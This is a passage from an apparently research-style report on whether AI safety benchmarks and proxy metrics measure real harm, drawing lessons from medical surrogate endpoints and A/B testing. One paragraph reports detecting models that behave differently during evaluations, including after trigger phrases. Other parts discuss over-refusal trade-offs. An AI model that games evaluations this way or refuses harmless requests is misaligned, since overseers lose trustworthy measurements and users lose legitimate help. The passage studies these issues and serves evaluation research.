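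A common cause may also affect both the surrogate and the outcome. A badly damaged heart might produce extra beats and be likely to stop. Patients with extra beats would then die more often even if the beats themselves did little harm, and suppressing the beats would leave the damage in place. A drug that suppressed them would then do more harm than good if it were even slightly toxic. Fleming and DeMets consider this kind of explanation plausible for CAST, but they stress that any explanation of such failures is speculative, because nobody fully understands how the disease and the drugs work.

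Finally, a drug may improve the surrogate in different patients from those whose survival depends on it. Suppose a drug corrects the surrogate in 60 of 100 patients and disrupts it in 20 others, and survival depends on the surrogate only in those 20. A good surrogate value then helps patients on average, and the drug improves the surrogate on average, but the drug kills up to 20 people and saves nobody. This can happen without any direct effect or common cause. A safety method could fail in the same way if it made a model refuse many more requests that nobody could use to cause harm, but slightly fewer of the rare requests that someone could use to cause it.

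Buyse and colleagues also note that later treatment can hide a good surrogate. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours did not disappear. If that treatment works, a drug with a low response rate can end up with the same survival as a drug with a high one. The correlation between the effects on response and survival then vanishes, even if response lies directly on the causal path to survival.

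### Comparing effects across trials

Medical researchers check a surrogate at the level at which people will use it. They collect many randomised trials, estimate each treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the final outcome, and see how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome. They usually report R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain. R² is the square of the intervention-level correlation.

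The table shows four results that Buyse and colleagues discuss. The last column converts each R² into ranking accuracy with the arcsine formula from the previous section, assuming a positive correlation.

| Setting | Surrogate and outcome | Trials (patients) | R² (95% interval) | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | Complete response; event-free survival | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 56% |
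| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival; overall survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | 87% |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) | 95% |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, newer trials | Progression-free survival; overall survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | 74% |

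Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. It proved to be a good surrogate for overall survival in trials of HER2-targeting drugs for early breast cancers that carry the HER2 protein. The analysis left out one outlying trial, and the two measures agree partly because a death counts towards both. The surrogate is still useful because it can give researchers an answer in roughly half the time. In these trials, it took about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to relapse or die.

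The colorectal cancer results show that a validated surrogate can stop working even if researchers keep measuring it the same way. Progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, predicted overall survival almost perfectly when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer after the first treatment failed. As more effective later treatments became available, a patient's survival depended less on how long the first drug had worked. A safety test that works today could lose its value in the same way if users give models new tools, or if developers add safeguards that catch only some failures.

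A good correlation across old treatments may not hold for a new kind. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets considered blood pressure a reliable guide to the benefits of low-dose diuretics, which trials had tested directly, but warned that it could mislead for newer drugs with other effects on the body. Evidence that a surrogate failed is also limited to the patients studied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts CAST's result for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors have wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions.

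### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Technology companies have a large advantage over medical researchers because they can run hundreds of randomised trials a year. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who don't see it. The outcome it ultimately cares about, often called the *north star*, may be long-term profit or the number of daily users. Such outcomes respond slowly and vary a lot by chance, so a test lasting a week or two often can't show whether the change helped. The company therefore searches its past tests for a metric that responds faster and on which the tested changes had effects in line with their effects on the north star.

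Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, did this for a large recommendation system, with daily active users as the north star. They ran each of about 300 experiments for 30 days and used the average over the last seven days as the long-term result. Among the 70 candidate metrics they compared, those more sensitive to changes tended to correlate less with the long-term result. The short-term value of the north star had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

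The researchers combined several metrics into a weighted average and searched for the weights that gave the best trade-offs between sensitivity and correlation. A combination is *Pareto optimal* if no other combination improves its sensitivity without lowering its correlation, or the reverse. To find such combinations, they divided sensitivity into narrow bands and looked for the highest correlation within each band. The company then has to pick one of these combinations.

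To compare proxies with a single number, they sort experiments by whether the proxy and the north star metric each showed a statistically significant fall or rise, or neither. They illustrate this with 1,000 simulated experiments.

| Short-term effect on the proxy | North star fell | No clear change | North star rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 34 | 203 | 3 |
| No clear change | 15 | 571 | 5 |
| Rose | 0 | 93 | 76 |

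The 34 and the 76 are *detections*, in which both metrics moved significantly in the same direction. The three cases in which the proxy fell and the north star rose are *mistakes*. The north star moved significantly in 133 experiments, so

proxy score = (detections − mistakes) / experiments with a significant north-star effect = (110 − 3) / 133 ≈ 0.80.

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores the middle column, where most of the proxy's signals fall. The proxy moved significantly in 409 experiments, and in 296 of those the north star showed no clear change. The table doesn't show how many of these 296 signals were false alarms and how many were real effects too small to detect in the north star. In their real experiments, Zito and colleagues found that following the proxy still improved the north star on average when the north star showed no clear change.

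The score also weights mistakes and detections equally. That may suit a company choosing between page layouts, but adopting a safety method that makes a model more dangerous could do far more harm than overlooking one that helps. If each mistake counted ten times as much, the same proxy would score (110 − 30) / 133, or 0.60.

Zito and colleagues tested their chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. The proxy produced significant results 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star, and its proxy score was 0.72, compared with 0.41 for the short-term north star. It never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star in these experiments, though it did in other analyses, in fewer than 1% of experiments.

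Even so, the company refits the proxy's weights every five or six months. It also uses *holdbacks*, in which a group of users does not receive the changes launched based on the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else shows whether those changes together improved the north star. The company caught some slightly harmful launches this way.

### Separating real effects from noise

An archive contains only estimates of each experiment's effects, and chance errors in those estimates can make a weak proxy look strong. If a test group happens to include unusually enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the north star will rise even if the change being tested did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues use invented data to show how large this distortion can be. The true effects on their proxy and north star have a correlation of 0.2, while the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice as much variance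 as the true effects. The measured effects therefore have a correlation of about 0.53.

Their method first fits a statistical model to the archive to separate the variation in true effects from the sampling error, whose size they can estimate within each experiment. It then chooses weights w for a combined proxy that maximise

w·c / √(wᵀ(Λ + Ξ)w).

Here c lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with the north star's, Λ describes how the true effects on the metrics vary together, and Ξ describes how the errors in the new experiment vary together. Investors use the same calculation to get the highest return for a given risk. The calculation doesn't give large weights to two metrics that carry the same information, just as a sensible investor doesn't buy two shares that always rise and fall together.

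Ξ shrinks as an experiment grows, so the method adjusts the weights to each experiment's size. On held-out data, the combined proxy had an estimated correlation of 0.30 with the true long-term effect, compared with 0.26 for the best single metric.

By the arcsine formula, a correlation of 0.30 gives only a 60% chance of predicting the direction of an effect correctly. That is low for a company whose experiments each involve roughly a million to 100 million users. This low accuracy is consistent with the nearly perfect record that Zito and colleagues report, because they counted mistakes only when both metrics showed a clear effect. Most changes to a mature product have very small effects, and a proxy is much less reliable at predicting the direction of small effects than of large ones.

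Provenzano found that removing shared sampling error can make a ranking of proxies worse. He also used a technique from earlier research on A/B tests that avoids the error in the first place. He randomly split the customers in each of 262 experiments into two halves, then compared the experiment's effect on a proxy in one half with its effect on the north star in the other. Because the halves contain different people, an unusual group of customers in one half cannot raise both measurements.

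This check also explains why the shared error was useful. Across 69 candidate proxies, those with more shared error tended to agree better with the north star across the two halves (rank correlation 0.65). A metric closely tied to profit among individual customers shares more of profit's chance variation, and on this platform it also tended to respond to changes in the same way as profit. The breast cancer example shows that a measure can be closely tied to an outcome among individuals without responding to changes in the same way.

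Provenzano then ranked the proxies on some of the experiments and tested the rankings on the rest. The methods that kept the shared error did best, in almost the order his simulations had predicted (a rank correlation of 0.93), although no method's difference from the uncorrected baseline was statistically significant. When he used the same customers both to make each decision and to evaluate it, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method more than doubled, from 0.249 to 0.562.

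Safety researchers can make the same error if they use one set of prompts, or one AI grader, to measure both a proxy and the property it stands for. A grader that gives higher scores to polite answers will make the two measurements agree more than they should. Using separate prompts and unrelated graders for the two measurements removes this source of false agreement.

A few experiments with large effects also dominated the comparison, so for a typical candidate the archive's 262 experiments provided about as much information as ten equally influential ones. A safety researcher who collects results from dozens of training methods may face the same problem if two or three drastic methods account for most of the variation.

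### Rebuilt test sets in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have checked their measures by building a second version of the test. For years, they had compared image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and many suspected that the field had slowly tuned its models to those particular images. If so, some of the apparent progress would disappear on new images of the same kind.

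For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. The models' ranking stayed largely the same, although models with almost equal scores sometimes swapped places. Each gain in accuracy on the old test went with a larger gain on the new one.

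Tuning to the old images doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their study is good evidence that a score can be wrong by more than ten points and still rank models well. But it compares two tests of the same skill, made in the same way, and neither test measures how well a classifier works in a hospital or a car. This is like checking one blood pressure monitor against another, which doesn't show whether lowering blood pressure saves lives.

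Language models are a harder case because their rankings often differ between benchmarks, even those meant to test similar skills. Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems studied why in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before testing the models on a benchmark, they gave each one the same additional training on that benchmark's practice data. The rankings then agreed much more closely, and a single underlying factor accounted for most of the differences in scores.

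The likely explanation is that some models' training data happens to contain many more questions in a benchmark's format than others', so the raw score mixes general ability with practice. Giving every model the same practice removes much of the difference in preparation.

Safety researchers can use this method to study what a model could do if someone trained it further, for example to help with a cyberattack. It is much less useful for measuring how a model behaves by default. Users receive the model as its developer released it, so researchers need to compare the released models. Training every model to refuse the kinds of requests in a safety benchmark would erase the differences between them. There is also little reason to expect a single factor behind safety scores, because a method that makes a model refuse more dangerous requests may do nothing to stop it from deceiving its operators.

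### What safety research can use instead

Medical researchers had trials that followed patients until they relapsed or died, and technology companies had hundreds of experiments with measured long-term results. Even the image researchers, who had no measure of real-world usefulness, could score dozens of existing models on a new test. Safety research mostly lacks a comparable record of past interventions with known effects on harm. Developers rarely publish how often their models cause harm in use, and they usually change many things between releases.

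Developers could build part of such an archive themselves. A company could keep a small random share of its users on the previous version of a model or safeguard, as Zito and colleagues do with holdbacks, and compare how often each version misbehaves. Distinguishing harm rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 conversations per version, by the calculation in the previous section. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect that many, but most outside researchers could not. The company would still need a way to recognise harm in the conversations, so the outcome it measured would also be a proxy, though one much closer to the property than a benchmark score. It would also have to decide whether it is acceptable to leave some users on a version it believes to be less safe. Medical researchers face the same question in trials, and CAST's investigators stopped giving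 two of the drugs once the deaths made the answer clear.

Researchers without access to users need other ways to check their metrics. They can compare forecasts made before a release with the released model's behaviour, which brings in real use but covers few models. They can also introduce a known flaw and see whether a metric detects it. Some technology companies deliberately make their product worse for a short time to see which metrics change, and safety researchers do something similar with *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. This shows whether a test detects that flaw, but not whether it will detect flaws that arise by accident. Rebuilding a safety benchmark with new prompts takes even less work, and would at least show whether a ranking depends on the particular prompts in the original.

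Anyone who assembles records from real use will have to account for how developers respond to test results. When a model does badly on a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer may add filters, restrict access or delay the release. If these safeguards work, the models with the worst scores will cause no more harm than the others, and the test will appear to predict nothing. Buyse and colleagues describe the same problem in cancer patients who receive stronger treatment after a poor response. Researchers could distinguish a useless test from one that people acted on only if the records included the safeguards each developer added after seeing the score.

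## What safety benchmarks turn out to measure

Records of real harm are scarce, but safety researchers have many benchmark scores. They can compare these scores to check whether two benchmarks for the same property measure the same thing, and whether a safety score mostly reflects something else, such as general ability. These comparisons cannot show whether a benchmark predicts harm.

### How to test what a score measures

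In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements that AI researchers have recently taken up. Scores for the same property should agree even when different methods produce them (*convergent validity*), and they should agree more than scores for different properties do (*discriminant validity*). Suppose two refusal benchmarks and a bias benchmark each rank the same models. The two refusal rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the bias ranking. If the bias ranking looks more like a ranking by reasoning ability than like rankings from other bias benchmarks, the bias benchmark probably measures reasoning.

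Scores can also agree because the tests share a method. Students who are good at multiple-choice questions will do well on multiple-choice tests of both history and biology, so the scores will overstate how closely knowledge of the two subjects is correlated. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring each of several properties by several methods and comparing all the results.

Researchers can also look inside a single benchmark. If one property accounts for the answers, then one number per model should predict which items it passes. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, expresses this as

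P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. In a safety benchmark, "passing" means giving the safe answer, so θ is a tendency to behave safely in whatever way the items test. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. A model whose ability is one unit higher passes 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3. Researchers estimate θ, a and b from a table of which models passed which items. They then check whether giving each model two or three abilities predicts held-out answers better than giving it one.

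A benchmark can pass all these tests and still be poor. Five benchmarks may agree perfectly because they all leave out long conversations. Failing the tests also doesn't prove that a benchmark is poor. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health. The total can be useful even if the five signs don't rise and fall together.

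### Scores that rise with general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first broad check of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They worried about "safetywashing", in which a developer trains a larger model and presents its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark to the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This sum captured 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after arranging the safety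 scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
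| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was about 0.68, so the top four safety benchmarks tracked capability at least as closely as capability benchmarks track one another. TruthfulQA also had a correlation of 0.83 with training compute, so a developer could expect a better score from a bigger training run without doing any safety research. On the last two benchmarks in the table, more capable models did worse.

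These were models from 2024 and earlier, but Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer set of 53 models. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their clearest case is accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model.

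A safety benchmark can still be valid if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more about medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which makes its users safer even if nobody intended that. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but add that such systems can also do more harm in malicious hands. They discuss the argument that smarter systems will cooperate more and the counterargument that a model may keep its skills in new situations but lose its good aims, and they don't think intuition can settle such disputes.

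Whether a safety score's correlation with capability is a problem depends on how the score is used. A score that tracks capability can still help someone choose which of two models to release, as long as it also tracks harm. To find out what a safety method added, researchers should compare the same model with and without the method, or at least compare models of similar capability.

Ren and colleagues give the example of the *Brier score*, which measures the squared gap between a forecaster's stated confidence and what happens, so lower is better. A model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, even though its confidence matches its accuracy equally well. Across chat models, the Brier score therefore mostly reflected accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. But Ren and colleagues note that it may work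 well for comparing calibration methods on one model, because accuracy then changes little. A benchmark that tracks capability across models may likewise be a good test of an intervention that doesn't change capability.

### Benchmarks for the same property often disagree

Many benchmarks loosely define what they should measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring problems with the phenomena measured, the tasks and the scoring, which undermined the conclusions people drew.

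Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Most (170) tested known risks with predetermined prompts, and 143 used single exchanges. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as signs of trends rather than exact figures.

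Safety properties are loosely defined, and benchmarks for the same property often disagree. Desai and colleagues collected scores on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and analysed 48 after dropping those that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings. They grouped the benchmarks by the property their designers said they measured. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models similarly. But among benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, correlations were often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore report better refusal or less bias on one benchmark while another benchmark for the same property showed the reverse.

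Some of this disagreement comes from broad labels. Two bias benchmarks might each work well but measure different things, such as gender bias in hiring and racial bias in medical advice. "Bias" is then a poor summary of either result, but that doesn't mean either test is bad.

Agreement also varies with the type of harm. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how five harm benchmarks ranked 13 open-weight models within ten categories. For fraud, the correlation between different benchmarks' rankings was 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.81 between a single benchmark's fraud ranking and its rankings for other harms. For privacy, the correlation between different benchmarks was only 0.29, compared with 0.69 between a single benchmark's privacy ranking and its rankings for other harms. Only four of the ten categories met Campbell and Fiske's requirement,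 and three of them did so by less than 0.01, which is far too small a margin to be meaningful with 13 models. The large gaps for privacy, political campaigning and hate are more informative. Benchmark designers can probably agree more easily on what counts as helping with fraud than on when an explanation of surveillance becomes a threat to someone's privacy.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks show the opposite problem, because their scores are closely but negatively related. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a project with the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward a model for refusing harmful requests, and the models' abilities on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and its correlations with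 the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of these harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different set of models.

A single safety score cannot represent a model's results across these benchmarks well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete results to test how few underlying factors could reproduce the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

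### The effect of the grader

The benchmarks may not measure what these factors are named for, because the factors also line up with three kinds of grading. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the refusal group. A text classifier and a program trained to compare texts grade the two in the truthfulness group. The two in the contextual harm group are graded by a simple search for certain phrases. Do-Not-Answer is in the truthfulness group even though it is a set of harmful requests, like HarmBench. So the factors could partly reflect how the benchmarks are graded. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarise a statistical pattern and are not validated constructs. They also say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

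Desai and colleagues tested directly for this kind of method effect. They asked whether two benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension or refusal agreed more if they shared a property or an answer format. Format was about twice as strong a predictor (a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for property). When they separated only the benchmarks graded by language models from all the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a property no longer predicted better agreement. Similarly, among tests of bias, a benchmark's gender-bias score agreed better with its own racial-bias score than with another benchmark's gender-bias score.

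These comparisons don't show whether the scoring procedures or the prompts caused the agreement. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested these separately by splitting each of five benchmarks into a set of prompts and a scoring procedure, and trying all 25 combinations. Each model answered every prompt once, and all five procedures scored the same answers. Changing the scoring procedure shifted a model's measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9). This evidence is only suggestive, since the pattern held for just eight of the 13 models.

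The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's procedure classified 97% of answers to its own prompts as unsafe, because it counted almost anything that looked like an answer as unsafe. The other four procedures classified between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe.

The models' rankings also changed in this experiment, which uniform harshness alone would not cause. The six most stable models, which included the safest and two of the least safe, barely changed places. One model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions, depending on the prompts and the scoring procedure. The least stable models were all in the middle of the ranking and all adapted for finance or medicine. This limits the benchmark's usefulness to developers, who rarely need one to know that a model stripped of its safeguards is less safe than one with its safeguards intact.

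### One benchmark, several properties

In *HELM Safety* (2024), Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tried to standardise safety testing by running many models through the same five benchmarks. The Stanford University project publishes an average score for each model. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart and colleagues examined the results of 81 models to see whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain their scores.

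Three of the four relevant prompt sets were nearly useless for comparing these models, because their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. HarmBench had a pass rate of 67%, so it supplied most of the information about which models refuse more. Its 398 usable items include direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues fitted item response models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. The best model with a single ability assigned the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%. A model with separate abilities for direct, contextual and copyright items raised this to 77% and did better in all five repeated tests.

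Copyright accounts for much of the difference. Across models, ability on copyright items correlated at only 0.45 with ability on direct harmful requests. By the arcsine formula from the section on ranking, a model that is better than another at refusing direct harmful requests has about a 65% chance of also being better on the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues suggest the correlation is low because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text in training, not on whether it recognises the request as harmful.

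Direct and contextual requests are much more alike, with a correlation of 0.79. Without the copyright items, estimating a separate ability for each of these two groups raised the typical probability of the actual outcomes only from about 75% to 76%. So HarmBench does not measure a single property, but it would come much closer without the copyright items, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Someone who wants to rank models by how well they refuse dangerous requests should probably leave those items out.

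Mixing direct, contextual and copyright items in HarmBench can also create false differences between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, the models still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models on each type of item separately, only one such difference remained. They warn that the narrower matching could hide real differences between the companies.

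Researchers who have fitted an item response theory model to a benchmark can also use it to flag items whose answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives an example from RM-Bench, a test of programs that judge answers. The item asks why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer key marks a response that invents a piece of hip-hop slang to explain the phrase as better than one that points out that the question makes no sense.

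The theory also allows much shorter tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's score on several individual benchmarks from about ten items, choosing each item based on the model's previous answers. This cuts the cost by 97–99%, so a developer could test every version of a model during training. However, the short test only estimates the score on the full benchmark, so it shares that benchmark's faults.

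A strange pattern of answers, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones, can also reveal that a model is behaving differently because of the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for such patterns in models instructed to be extremely cautious during an evaluation, either on one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. The check caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious on every item, because their answers look just like those of a genuinely stricter model. Comparing these models' results with their earlier scores caught 84% of them. A model that had learned to hide the change would presumably be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

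### How weights change a ranking

An average of several benchmarks depends on the weight of each one, and people often set these weights without meaning to. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones that look dangerous, while model B refuses 85% and answers 90%. With equal weights, A scores 77.5 and B scores 87.5. If the suite has four harmful-request benchmarks with the same results and one over-refusal benchmark, A scores 88 and B scores 86. A looks safer only because the suite contains four versions of the same test. A scores higher whenever refusing harmful requests has more than 75% of the weight.

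One principled way to choose the weights is the correction that Yu and colleagues propose for how common each kind of request is:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using request frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four published results do not match the formula, so the table gives both the recalculated and published figures.

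| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused, per 10,000 requests (recalculated) | Unrefused, per 10,000 requests (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 15 | 115 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 90 | 12 |

The correction reverses the top two categories. In the published figures, unrefused requests about violence are almost ten times as common as those about sexual content, but the correct calculation makes those about sexual content about six times as common as those about violence. Yu and colleagues' main point still holds, because refusal rates between 80% and 98% still correspond to very different frequencies of unrefused requests.

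The same request frequencies can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model X refuses 99% of requests in the first three categories but only 80% of sexual requests, while model Y refuses 90% in all four. X has the higher average refusal rate, at 94%. But X would fail to refuse about 120 requests per 10,000, compared with 69 for Y, because sexual requests are much more common than the others.

Severity matters as well as frequency, since helping someone plan an attack is much worse than writing an erotic story. If an unrefused request in the first three categories does more than about seven times as much harm as one for sexual content, X is the safer model after all. How much worse one harm is than another is a judgment that no benchmark can supply, and using an unweighted average also involves a judgment, namely that all the harms are equally bad.

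Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. To estimate the total burden, they combined the quality of the replies with the severity of each situation and rough estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot. The table shows their results for conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury. The last column divides the estimated total burden by the number of conversations.

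| Model | Replies rated below "Good" | Conversations per month | Total burden | Burden per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | 0.52 |

Each model does best on a different measure. Gemini has the smallest share of poor replies, GPT has the lowest burden per conversation, and Claude has the lowest total. Claude's total is low because Yu and colleagues estimate that only 3% of these teenagers use it, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. The total might reasonably matter to a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, but it doesn't help a parent choose a chatbot.

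The figures are rough. The stated formula gives Gemini, with an estimated 10% of users, about 7,800 conversations a month, not 14,000. Its burden would then be about 4,300, which doesn't change how the totals rank. The AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled judgments, so the small difference in the share of poor replies may not be real.

### Remedies

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built."

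Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. This addresses part of the problem that Ren and colleagues found, because it would exclude ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise moral considerations, and include tests of how a model behaves. But the definition cannot fully separate safety from capability. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for the right dose of a drug, and the model needs medical knowledge to answer safely. Ren and colleagues recommend that designers measure and report how closely each new safety benchmark tracks capability, even when the distinction seems clear.

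Anthropic's definition also includes how severe the harm would be, which most of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review leave out. A severity scale would help researchers choose weights if its designers can justify the scale.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks applicants to its $5 million research grant programme on users' wellbeing to state precisely what they are measuring, including what counts as a pass or a fail, and to cite evidence for why it matters. Precise definitions would make it easier to tell whether two benchmarks disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things. Applicants should also count both harmful replies and needless refusals as failures, so that a model cannot get a perfect score by refusing everything.

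Even with a clear definition, evaluators must still choose a grader and weights. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the full scoring procedure, including the grader's instructions and the threshold for an unsafe answer, and showing whether the conclusion holds under a different procedure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would report each ability separately and have evaluators justify the weights in any combined score. The simplest way to apply this advice when comparing two safety methods is to run both through a second grader and a second set of weights before choosing between them.

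Designers can also check a new benchmark before anyone relies on it. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, so a designer only needs to run some of the same models on the new benchmark and compare the rankings. A bias benchmark would fail this check if it ranked the models in the same order as a reasoning benchmark.

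## Whether test results predict behaviour after release

Two benchmarks can agree closely and both be wrong about how a model behaves once people use it. To check a test against real use, researchers have to forecast the model's behaviour before release and then count what the released model does. OpenAI has done this for several versions of the model behind ChatGPT.

### Replaying real conversations

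In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release, using a method they call *deployment simulation*. They take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and made-up tool results. If 50 of 200,000 replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 25 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates it finds with the forecasts.

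The test conversations have nearly the same mix of requests as real use, so nobody has to estimate how common each kind is or correct for prompts that testers chose for their difficulty.

The rate after release is still a proxy, since the grader checks for forbidden or dishonest replies, not injuries or losses. The forecast uses the same grader, so the two rates agree more closely than they should. The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

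Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports the results of this test in system cards and uses them in launch decisions. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

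### Predicting which version misbehaves less

To rank two versions of a model, a method only has to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine of the 20 kinds have a test made up of difficult prompts, and the model changed three times, which gives 27 comparisons.

| Change in the real rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
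| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
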